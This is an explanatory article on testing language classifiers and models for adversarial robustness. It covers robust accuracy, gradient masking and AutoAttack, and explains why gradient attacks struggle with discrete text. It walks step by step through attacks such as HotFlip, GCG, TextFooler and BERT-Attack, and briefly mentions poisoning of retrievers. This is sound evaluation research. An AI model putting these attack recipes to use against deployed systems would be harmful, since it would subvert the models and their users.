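# White-box and black-box tests of adversarial robustness in language processing

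## What an adversarial test measures

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Early research focused on spam filters and image classifiers. In the early 2010s, researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an otherwise accurate classifier misclassify a photograph. Language models have the same weakness. A misspelling, a synonym or an extra sentence can change the label a model gives a film review, even though a reader would understand the review the same way.

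An attack is a procedure that searches for input changes that make a model fail. Testers measure robustness by running an attack and counting how often it succeeds, so the result depends on both the model and how well the attack searches. White-box attacks use the model's internals, while black-box attacks, which most published tests on text have used, rely only on its outputs.

### Definitions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, state the search for one as an optimisation problem. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the original input and $l$ the label that $f$ gives it. The attacker wants the altered input $x'$ that solves

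$$\min_{x'} \|x - x'\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = l,\; f(x') = l',\; l \neq l'$$

This is the nearest input to $x$ that gets a different label, where the double bars denote distance. Distance is easy to define for images because an image is a list of pixel brightnesses, and a common choice is the largest change to any single pixel. The formula does not include the correct label. It relies on the assumption that $x'$ is so close to $x$ that both have the same correct label.

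Many tests fix how much change to allow and check whether any harmful change exists within that limit. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) call these fixed-budget attacks and distinguish them from minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest harmful change. An input's perturbation set is every version of it that the rules allow. For small colour photographs, the usual set contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 8/255 of the brightness range. For text, a tester might allow every version of a review that replaces at most two words with synonyms from a fixed list.

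Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model gets right on every member of the perturbation set, the unaltered input included. With $n$ inputs, right labels $y_i$ and perturbation sets $\Delta(x_i)$,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \in \Delta(x_i)\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. A single error anywhere in the set costs the model the whole input. Accuracy under attack asks for less: it is the share of inputs that the model still gets right after one particular attack has tried. The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack achieves its goal.

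### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Suppose a tester has ten film reviews of twenty words each and a list of ten synonyms for every word. If an attack may replace at most two words, each review has 19,201 allowed versions, which is few enough to run the model on all of them. The tester does this and also tries two attacks, A and B, which each test only a few hundred versions.

| Review | Unaltered text | Does an error exist in the set? | Does A find one? | Does B find one? |
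|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | no | no | no |
| 5 | right | yes | no | no |
| 6 | right | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | right | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 and 9 | right | yes | no | yes |
| 10 | wrong | yes | not tried | not tried |

The model scores 90% on the unaltered reviews, 70% under attack A and 60% under attack B. If a review counts as lost when either attack succeeds on it, accuracy is 50%. Robust accuracy is 40%, because review 5 has an error that neither attack found. If someone modified the model so that both attacks no longer found any errors, but every error remained, accuracy under attack would rise to 90% and robust accuracy would still be 40%.

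Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, as long as the attack stays within the perturbation set and the correct answer doesn't change. Every review the attack breaks is breakable, but the attack may miss others. A successful attack produces an error that anyone can check, whereas a failed attack could mean either that no error exists or that the search was poor.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point in terms of loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's output is. For a model with weights $\theta$, $L(\theta)$ is the average worst loss over the perturbation sets, and $\hat{L}(\theta, f)$ is the average loss on the inputs that a particular attack $f$ produces. The paper calls the gap $L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$ the model's "obscurity" to that attack. An ordinary test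 score has no such gap, only chance error that shrinks as the test set grows. An attack-based score errs in the model's favour, and reducing that error takes a better attack rather than a larger test set.

Checking every version is usually impossible. If the attack may replace any number of words in those twenty-word reviews, each review has $11^{20}$ versions, more than 600 billion billion. For images, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, which means no known method stays fast in the worst case. A mathematical proof can sometimes give a certified bound, a minimum that robust accuracy cannot fall below, but this minimum is often very low.

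The attack success rate needs care because its denominator varies. Attack A broke two reviews, which is 22% of the nine it tried and 20% of all ten. A tester who also counts review 10 as a success would report 30%. Cinà and colleagues divide by the whole dataset. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that papers differ on whether the model must have been right before the attack. The rate also depends on the size of the perturbation set. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that are not comparable.

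It is harder to tell whether an attack succeeded on a chatbot than on a classifier, because judging whether a reply is harmful is less straightforward than spotting a wrong label. Researchers now commonly leave that judgement to another language model. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways this can go wrong. For example, many of these models count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless.

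### Two reasons for testing

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes two reasons people run these tests. One is to defend against a real opponent, such as a spammer who rewords a message until it passes the filter. The other is to learn how a system behaves at its worst. The paper gives the example of an engineer who may want to know how a self-driving car copes with the worst possible scene, without believing that anyone will try to make it crash.

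Ordinary testing is bad at finding rare failures. In their 2019 guide to robustness testing, Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. An attack searches for it deliberately, so if a powerful attack finds nothing, that is good evidence that the system will not fail by chance either. But an error in the perturbation set shows only that the model can fail on a harmless rewording, not how often users will encounter such errors.

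The two reasons call for different tests. Someone protecting a spam filter from outsiders can reasonably consider only what outsiders are able to do, and leave out attacks that need the filter's weights. Someone who wants to know how good the model is can't justify leaving them out, because the misread review exists whether or not an attacker could find it, and a customer may type it by accident. Attack strength therefore matters even when there is no attacker, since a weak attack makes the model look better than it is.

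### What an attack may use

A white-box attack may use the weights, internal states and gradients of the target model, which is the model under attack or under test. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, and which outputs it receives makes a large difference. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive with a score of 0.83, and swapping in a synonym lowers the score to 0.71. A score-based attack can use that drop to decide to keep the synonym and look for a second one. A label-only attack receives "positive" both times, which gives it almost no information about whether the synonym helped. Label-only attacks can still be strong. Carlini and colleagues report that, on images, one such attack often needed changes almost as small as those of the best white-box attacks, though it used many more queries.

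An attacker who has a model's scores and weights as well as its labels can do anything that an attacker with only the labels can. A thorough white-box test therefore covers black-box attackers too, but the reverse is not true. Another reason to assume full access is Kerckhoffs' principle, which security engineers use to mean that a defence should hold up even when the opponent knows how it works.

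White-box access and the use of gradients are separate matters. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that number rises. A computer that has the model's weights can calculate all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. An attack is gradient-based if it uses these slopes to choose its changes to the input. An evaluator with full access can instead search by trial and error. An attacker with no access to the target can compute gradients on a different model and try the resulting inputs on the target, which is called a transfer attack. An attacker can also estimate slopes from the target's outputs. SPSA, the method Uesato and colleagues used, nudges every number in the input up or down at random, compares the output with that of the opposite nudge, and averages over many such pairs.

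All of this is easiest to picture for an input whose numbers can change slightly, but text is made of discrete tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. If "film" is the third item in a vocabulary of 50,000, a language model represents it as a one-hot vector with 50,000 entries, with a 1 in third place and 0 everywhere else. The model multiplies this vector by a large table of learned numbers, which selects the table's third column. That column is the token's embedding and typically contains several hundred numbers or more. The model's later calculations use continuous quantities, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the embedding. However, only 50,000 points in the embedding space correspond to tokens, and an attacker who has to submit text can use only those.

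### How image research came to trust gradient tests

The earliest fast attack on image classifiers took one step. It computed the gradient of the loss and moved every pixel by the full permitted amount, up or down, in whichever direction raised the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for many small steps, a method called projected gradient descent:

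$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, sgn keeps only the sign of each slope, and $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest point of the perturbation set if a step leaves it. The attack starts from a random point in the set and can restart from others. The table shows how the attack affected one network that reads handwritten digits, with the same perturbation set throughout.

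| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| One gradient step | 95.6% |
| 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
| 100 steps, one start | 91.8% |
| 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |
| Transfer from a separately trained copy (100 steps, 20 starts) | 95.7% |

The attack found more than twice as many errors in the fifth row as in the second, on the same network. Mądry and colleagues also ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on single images and found that it kept reaching much the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

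That still left models whose gradients are no use to an attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference that year, all with unproven claims to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design made the gradients missing, random, vanishingly small or enormous, while the adversarial examples remained. This is a kind of gradient masking, which is any property of a model that hides the signal an attack follows without removing the errors. The researchers broke six of the seven defences completely and one in part.

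One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. A slight change in brightness usually leaves this row unchanged, so an attack has no gradient to follow. The designers had attacked their model with their own method for such discrete inputs and reported 50% accuracy, or 80% after they had also trained the model on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues ran the model forwards unchanged, but replaced the steps with a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient. Accuracy fell to 0%, or 30% with adversarial training. The problem was already visible in the designers' own results, where a transfer attack had lowered the 80% to 67%. An attack with less access to the model should not do better than one with more, and when it does, the attack with more access is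 probably not working properly. Athalye and colleagues list this among five warning signs; another is that a single-step attack does better than one with many steps. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, later cautioned that obfuscated gradients can still explain a model's score when none of the five signs appears.

This led to the habit of using adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned for a particular defence. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that such attacks have defeated more than 50 published defences. Because adaptive attacks take skill and time, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a minimum test that anyone could run without tuning.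 Their suite, AutoAttack, combines three gradient-based attacks with one score-based black-box attack, and a model fails on an input if any of the four succeeds. They tested 49 published models without random components and found lower accuracy under attack than the original papers reported for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight.

The individual results show why a suite is better than a single attack. One model kept 89.48% accuracy under the first gradient-based attack and 0.00% under the second, which differed mainly in its loss function. On another model, one gradient-based attack found no errors and the best one reduced accuracy to 32.34%, while the black-box attack reduced it to 20.44%. The black-box attack was also the best single attack, or tied for best, on all nine handwritten-digit models. Gradient-based attacks were therefore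 not always the strongest, even on images, but one of them was strongest on nearly every colour-photograph model.

AutoAttack became the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that at the default setting its changes are so easy to detect that they would hardly ever succeed in practice. This objection is fair for defence against real attackers but has little force when the aim is to know the model's worst case. A more awkward finding for anyone who runs such tests is that the same attack can perform very differently in different software libraries. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks by how close they came to the best known result, and the step-adjusting form of projected gradient descent that AutoAttack uses scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another.

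Croce and colleagues also excluded some models from the leaderboard, including any whose gradient with respect to the input is generally zero. Testing those models would have required gradient-free attacks, which the researchers considered less effective.

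## Analysis: why gradients are hard to use on text

Attacks on images can change the input by tiny amounts, so they can follow the gradient in small steps and recompute it after each one. Attacks on text have to swap, insert or delete whole characters or words, and the gradient at the current word may be a poor predictor of the loss at a different one.

### No small steps

Stored images are discrete too. A pixel's brightness usually takes one of 256 levels, and a perturbation limit of 8/255 allows a mid-range pixel only 17 of them. But neighbouring levels are so close together that an attack can treat brightness as continuous and round at the end with almost no loss of effectiveness.

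A word can't be changed by a small amount. Replacing "film" with "movie" changes the one-hot vector exactly as much as replacing it with "sausage", because in both cases one entry drops from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1. The gradient at "film" describes how the loss would change if the input became 99% "film" and 1% "movie", but text can't contain such a mixture.

An attacker can instead move a word's embedding, but as Belinkov and Glass point out, the resulting vector may not correspond to any word. The usual fix is to round it to the nearest token embedding. After a small move, the nearest token is probably the original one, so the text doesn't change. Rounding after a large move may change the loss considerably. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) reduces the first problem by letting small moves add up. It keeps the unrounded vector between steps and updates it with the gradient computed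 at the rounded one.

A tester could also skip the rounding and count errors on the moved embeddings. That test uses a different perturbation set, full of vectors that no text produces, so a model might fail on many of them while handling every real rewording correctly. Training on such vectors also doesn't protect a model very well against changes to actual text. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a news classifier by changing individual characters and succeeded on 98.16% of articles. The attack still succeeded on 87.43% after the classifier was trained on noisy embeddings, and on 69.32% after it was trained on real character changes. The second kind of training had an advantage because the final attack also changed characters, but the gap is large.

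### Distance, position and meaning

The formula for an adversarial example in the previous section minimises a distance, but Belinkov and Glass note that there is no clear way to measure the distance between two sentences. Researchers have counted changed characters or words, compared word embeddings and compared representations of whole sentences. These measures can give very different results. For example, changing "this was a good movie" to "this was a bad movie" reverses the meaning with a single word, while "I enjoyed this film" means much the same as the original despite sharing almost no words with it.

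A change that looks small to a reader can also greatly alter the model's representation of a word. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the new word's nearest neighbours in the classifier's representation included "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the closest five. There is no agreed way to measure distance between texts, which affects the attack as well as the scoring. When an image leaves the perturbation set, projected gradient descent can bring it back by trimming each pixel to its limit, but there is no comparable operation for a list of permitted synonyms.

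Text attacks also have to choose where to make their changes. An image attack can change every pixel at once, but an attack on a review may be allowed to change only one or two words, and the best position depends on the replacement. Suppose a review contains the phrase "a slow film with a fine cast". Replacing "slow" with "unhurried" raises the loss by 0.1, and replacing it with "sluggish" raises it by 0.9. Replacing "fine" with "good" or "decent" raises it by 0.5 or 0.6. On average "fine" is the better word to replace, but the best single swap is at "slow", so an attack that chooses a position before comparing replacements will miss it. Each swap also changes the gradients at all the other words, so Ebrahimi and colleagues compute a new gradient after each edit and keep several partly edited texts as candidates.

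*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) shows how much the choice of position can matter. The attack targets dense retrievers, which are search systems that represent queries and passages as vectors and return the passages closest to a query. The attacker writes a passage that the system will return for as many queries as possible. An earlier gradient-based method picked one position at random and considered 150 replacements there. Su and colleagues considered five replacements at each of 30 positions, also 150 in total, and moved on to lower-ranked tokens if none of them helped. Against one retriever, this raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points on one dataset and 17 on another, though the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes.

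Finally, the loss does not measure whether the text still makes sense or still has the same right answer. If a classifier works properly, swapping "good" for "bad" in a positive review should raise the loss sharply, and the gradient may well point toward that swap. The result is a negative review that the model has classified correctly. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore restricted the swaps in their attack on a word-level sentiment classifier. A replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original, and the cosine similarity of their embeddings (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) had to be above 0.8. It could not be another form of the same word, and common words such as "the" could not be replaced. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled the classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. That low figure reflects how few swaps the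 rules allowed at least as much as the strength of the classifier. Human readers have to judge whether such rules preserve meaning.

Another approach is to add a fluency term to the objective, but fluency conflicts with the search's main goal. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) tried this in *ADAPT*, using a gradient-guided search for prompts that produce a chosen internal response in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. Without the fluency term, the search usually produced gibberish that mixed languages, punctuation and fragments of words. Adding the term made the search less effective at producing the chosen response, and more so as the penalty increased.

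### Estimating the effect of a swap

Most gradient-based attacks on text accept that a swap is a jump and use the gradient to predict where the jump will lead. Ebrahimi and colleagues derived the standard prediction. Let $J(x)$ be the loss on a text $x$ that has token $a$ at position $i$. Replacing $a$ with $b$ adds a vector $v$ to the input, with $-1$ in the entry for $a$, $+1$ in the entry for $b$ and 0 everywhere else. For a short enough move, the loss changes by roughly the gradient multiplied by the move. Only two entries of $v$ are not zero, so only two slopes remain:

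$$J(x+v) - J(x) \;\approx\; \nabla_x J \cdot v \;=\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

This is the first-order estimate: the gradient at the new token's one-hot entry minus the gradient at the old one's.

The same estimate has a second form, which Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, use. Because each embedding is a one-hot vector multiplied by the model's table, the slope for token $b$ equals the dot product of $b$'s embedding $e_b$ with the gradient at the current embedding. The estimate then becomes

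$$(e_b - e_a)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_a} J$$

The first factor is the jump from the old embedding to the new one.

Gradients are attractive because they take far less computation than testing each swap. A review of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a million possible single-token swaps. Measuring the effect of every swap exactly takes about a million runs of the model, while estimating them all with gradients takes one forward pass, one backward pass and a multiplication by the embedding table. *CamoDocs* (2026), which describes an attack that plants misleading documents where a language model will retrieve them, still uses the gradient estimate for this reason.

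The estimate is exact if the loss is a straight line between the two embeddings. Otherwise Taylor's theorem gives the error. Writing $d = e_b - e_a$ for the jump,

$$J(e_b) - J(e_a) \;=\; d^{\top}\nabla J(e_a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure curvature, at some point between the two embeddings. With the same curvature, doubling the length of the jump quadruples the error. The estimate itself only doubles. An attack that looks for the largest estimates therefore tends to favour distant tokens, and those are the ones for which the estimate is least reliable.

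### A worked example

Suppose embeddings have a single dimension and the loss is $J(e) = 2e - e^2$. The current word is at $e = 0$, where the loss is 0, and the only other words are at 0.5 and 3. The slope is $J'(e) = 2 - 2e$, which is 2 at the current word.

| Replacement | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Word at 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Word at 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 − 9 = −3 |

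An attacker who trusts the estimates and wants to raise the loss will choose the word at 3, which lowers the loss. The loss rises until $e = 1$ and then falls, but the attacker can't tell this from the slope at 0. The error is $e^2$ in both rows, so it is 36 times as large for the word that is six times as far away.

Moving the embedding and then rounding it to the nearest word does no better here. With a step size of 0.1, a gradient step moves the point from 0 to 0.2. The nearest word is still the one at 0, so rounding undoes the move, and every repetition gives the same result. If the attack keeps the unrounded point, as in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, the second step reaches 0.4, which rounds to the better word at 0.5. The attacker needs to record that word, because the slope at 0.5 is still positive and the point keeps moving up. On the sixteenth step it reaches 1.8, which rounds to the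 word at 3.

### Measurements on real models

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and how badly the estimate performs there has to be measured. Cardoso and colleagues tested this most directly, while searching for prompts that strongly activate a chosen "latent", one output of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of signals, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content, such as text about magnets.

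The test used 50 latents from different layers of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, the researchers had already run a gradient-guided search called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) on six prompts. They went back to the saved runs of the most and least successful prompts and generated new single-token swaps in two ways. They drew 64 from the 1,024 tokens with the best first-order estimates, and another 64 from tokens to which the model assigned high probability at that position. They then computed the real effect of every swap.

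Among the first 64, the swaps that improved the prompt were spread almost evenly over the shortlist's 1,024 ranks. If the estimate were accurate, most of them would have come from the top.

The shortlist held the top-ranked 0.4% of Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The even spread therefore shows that the estimate barely orders tokens within that group, but not whether the group is better than a random selection. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, better-ranked tokens did produce more improvements. Within the shortlist, the highest ranks contributed a disproportionate share of the total gain, so the estimate occasionally found very good swaps even though it was a poor guide to which swaps would help at all.

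The gradient estimates had a different weakness for swaps to which the model assigned high probability. Many of the helpful swaps had middling estimates, and some, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, ranked at the very bottom. A search limited to the best-ranked tokens would miss them.

It is also unclear how far the finding applies to ordinary robustness tests. It comes from one model, and the goal was to activate an internal signal rather than make a classifier give a wrong answer. Some latents respond to only one token in the vocabulary, which may make them unusually hard to target with a gradient. The search could also produce nonsense, whereas robustness tests usually restrict replacements to words with similar meanings. If those words also have nearby embeddings, the estimate should be more accurate for them.

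Su and colleagues obtained a more favourable result on dense retrievers when they compared the gradient's ranking of swaps with the true one. The swap the gradient ranked first was the best one 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. A random choice from 30,000 tokens would be among the ten best about 0.03% of the time.

Two other experiments bear on the idea that distance causes the errors. Wu and colleagues searched for glitch tokens, which a model cannot repeat back when asked. Their method estimates how uncertain the model will be about each token, but only for the nearest neighbours of the current one, 32 by default. Across ten open models, the number of glitch tokens among the first 1,000 candidates generally fell as the neighbourhood grew. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the estimate getting worse with distance. Another possible explanation is that glitch tokens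 cluster in embedding space, as earlier research they cite found, so a search that stays close to one might find others even with a poor estimate.

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, tried to improve the estimate instead of restricting its range. They searched for a prompt that makes GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce a particular toxic comment. An older method, AutoPrompt, uses the gradient at the current token. Their method puts several random tokens in the same position, computes the gradient at each and averages the results. On three-token comments that at least one run of any method produced, averaging succeeded 58% of the time and AutoPrompt 29%. The comment was fixed in advance, so averaging accounts for the difference between the two methods.

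Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging reduces noise and describes the loss better far from the current word. In the worked example, the slopes at the three words are 2, 1 and −4, which average −1/3. This average gives estimated changes of about −0.17 for the word at 0.5 and −1 for the word at 3. Both estimates are wrong, but the better word now ranks first. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) reports that averaging also helps in attacks on embedding models, the kind of model that dense retrievers use.

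### Why a weak signal can still help

An attack can use the estimate only to make a shortlist, then run the model on every text in the shortlist and keep the one with the highest true loss. In the worked example, an attacker who checks both words finds changes of 0.75 and −3 and picks the right word, even though the estimate ranked the two incorrectly.

Even a slightly better shortlist can make an attack much more likely to succeed. Suppose 1% of possible swaps would fool a model. Fifty random swaps then have about a 39% chance of including at least one that works. If the gradient raises the share of working swaps in the shortlist to 5%, the chance rises to 92%, even though 19 out of 20 candidates still fail. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) extends this reasoning by replacing the exact gradient with a prediction that takes less compute, while still using exact losses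 to choose the best candidate.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what rechecking adds. They took 300 passages, chose 30% of the token positions at random and replaced the tokens there in several ways. The table shows GPT-2's average loss.

| Replacement at each chosen position | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None (original text) | 3.92 |
| Random token | 8.52 |
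| Token with the best estimate | 8.91 |
| Best of the top 50 after exact checks | 11.03 |
| Best of the top 100 after exact checks | 11.65 |

The gradient's first choice did little better than a random token, while checking 50 candidates did much better. The first comparison is not quite fair, because the attack kept a swap only if it raised the loss, while the random swaps were all kept. More seriously, Chan and colleagues did not test the best of 50 random tokens. Some of the gain must come from having 50 tries, and without that control the results don't show how much the gradient contributed.

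Exact checks also require a lot of computation. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) tries to reconstruct a prompt from a model's output, and one of its GCG settings checks 700 candidates in each of 700 rounds, which takes about 490,700 forward passes. Rechecking also cannot recover a good token that was left off the shortlist, such as the punctuation that the estimate undervalued in Gemma.

Checking a candidate swap requires only the model's scores, so a score-based black-box attack can do it too. The gradient helps choose which swaps to check, which is more useful when there are many candidates. In a 20-token review, an attack that may use any of 50,000 tokens at each position has about a million possible single swaps and needs some way to narrow them down. If the attack is limited to ten synonyms for each word, there are only 200 swaps, and it can check them all without a gradient.

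## The published record: how black-box attacks became the standard

Gradient attacks on text came first. In January 2018, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* that researchers had proposed various white-box attacks on text but paid little attention to black-box ones. Within about two years, most of the well-known attacks were black-box attacks that tried substitutes and checked the model's scores.

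### The first black-box tests

The earliest of these tests searched very little. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, studied models that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. At the end of the paragraph, they added a sentence that looked like an answer but wasn't one. For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", the extra sentence was "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." A program changed names and other words in the question, made up an answer and combined them into a statement. Crowd workers then fixed the grammar. The attack ran the model on each approved version, usually no more than five, and kept the one that produced the worst answer. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) fell from 75.4% to 36.4%.

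Jia and Liang also built an attack that searched much more extensively. It added ten words, without regard for order or grammar, and improved them one position at a time by trying common words and words from the question. This took up to thousands of queries per question. The four models tested against both attacks scored an average of 31.3% with the grammatical sentences and 6.7% with the word lists.

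Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested translation models on misspelled text without searching for the most harmful errors. They collected real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' essays, and put them into the test texts. They also made artificial errors, for example by swapping two neighbouring letters in every word of four or more letters. One French-to-English model's BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, fell from 42.5 to 17.4 with the real misspellings and to 10.5 with the swaps. Google Translate fell from 43.3 to 16.7 on French text with real misspellings. Because the errors did not depend on the model, these scores measure typical performance on badly spelled text. A search for the most harmful misspelling of each word would probably have produced lower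 scores.

Gao and colleagues' attack, DeepWordBug, uses the model's scores to decide which words to misspell. One version replaces each word in turn with the "unknown" token, which a word-level model uses for anything outside its vocabulary, and measures how far the score falls. It then misspells the words that caused the largest falls. A reader still recognises "herat" as "heart", but the model treats it as an unknown word. On Yelp reviews, this lowered the accuracy of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, from 95.9% to 37.8%. Misspelling randomly chosen words lowered it only to 95.4%, so almost all of the drop came from choosing the right words.

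Later in 2018 the method moved from misspellings to synonyms. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and combines the best to make new ones. Their population was 60 altered copies of a review. To alter a copy, the attack picks a random word and finds its eight nearest neighbours in an existing embedding space adjusted to place synonyms close together. It uses a language model to select the four that best fit the context, then substitutes the one that most raises the target model's score for the wrong label. If no copy fools the model, the attack picks pairs of copies, favouring those with high scores, and makes each new copy by taking each word at random from one of the two parents. It then alters the new copies and repeats the process for up to 20 rounds.

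The genetic attack succeeded on 97% of film reviews while changing at most 20% of the words. Applying the same synonym swaps one after another, without the genetic algorithm's breeding step, succeeded on 52%. The genetic attack succeeded 70% of the time on a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences it could alter in that task averaged only nine words, which left few places to make changes.

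### One attack step by step

Most later attacks dropped the population and improved a single text. The best-known example is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, used against BERT, a language model from Google that many researchers were then adapting for classification. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score for the right label falls. Rank the words by this drop, and leave out common ones such as "the".
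2. Take the highest-ranked word and list up to 50 substitutes, the words whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to it, with a minimum of 0.7.
3. Discard any substitute that is a different part of speech, or that makes the sentence too different from the original according to a separate model that compares sentences.
4. Run the target model with each remaining substitute. If any of them changes the label, use the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the right label's score most, and go back to step 2 with the next word.

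Suppose a classifier gives "The plot is dull and the acting is poor" a score of 0.96 for negative. Deleting "dull" lowers the score to 0.71, deleting "poor" lowers it to 0.80, and deleting any other word hardly changes it, so the attack starts with "dull". Three substitutes pass the filters: "boring" scores 0.94, "tedious" 0.90 and "bland" 0.62. None of them changes the label, so the attack keeps "bland", which has the lowest score, and moves on to "poor". Replacing "poor" with "weak" gives 0.55. Replacing it with "inadequate" gives 0.41, which changes the label to positive, and the attack stops. It has used one query for the original text, nine for the deletions and five for the substitutes.

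The attack is greedy: it takes the best available change at each step and never goes back. That makes it cheap. For a text of 20 words with 50 substitutes each, an attack that changes five words needs one query for the original, 20 for the ranking and 5 × 50 for the substitutes:

$$1 + 20 + 5 \times 50 = 271$$

The number of ways to change exactly five words is far larger:

$$\binom{20}{5} \times 50^5 = 15{,}504 \times 312{,}500{,}000 \approx 4.8 \text{ trillion}$$

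At a thousand queries per second, the greedy attack would take about a quarter of a second and the full search about 150 years. Real attacks need fewer than 271 queries, because the filters remove many substitutes and the attack often stops before the fifth word. Jin and colleagues needed an average of 166 queries on film reviews of about 20 words. They reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words, or three to four per review.

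### Variations on the recipe

Other attacks followed the same plan but changed individual steps. PWWS, which Ren and colleagues published in 2019, takes its synonyms from a dictionary. It also tests the substitutes for every word before choosing which word to change first, because a less important word may have a more damaging synonym. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) compared this kind of ranking with a simpler one that replaced each word with the unknown token. On film reviews, with all limits on similarity removed, the PWWS-style ranking needed 894 queries per review and changed 10.0% of the words, while the simpler ranking needed 154 queries and changed 16.6%.

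*BERT-ATTACK* (2020), by Li, Ma and colleagues, replaced the synonym list with a second copy of BERT. BERT learned language by filling in missing words, so it can suggest words that suit the whole sentence, and a single run produces suggestions for every position. But it can also suggest a word's opposite, because "good" and "bad" suit most sentences equally well, so for sentiment tests Li and colleagues had to remove antonyms with a dictionary. *BAE* (2020), by Garg and Ramakrishnan, appeared in the same month and used the same idea. According to *Breaking BERT* (2025), BAE can insert new words as well as replace existing ones.

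Li and colleagues compared three attacks on a BERT model that classified film reviews averaging 215 words. The model classified 90.9% of the unaltered reviews correctly.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack (2018) | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| TextFooler (2019) | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| BERT-Attack (2020) | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |

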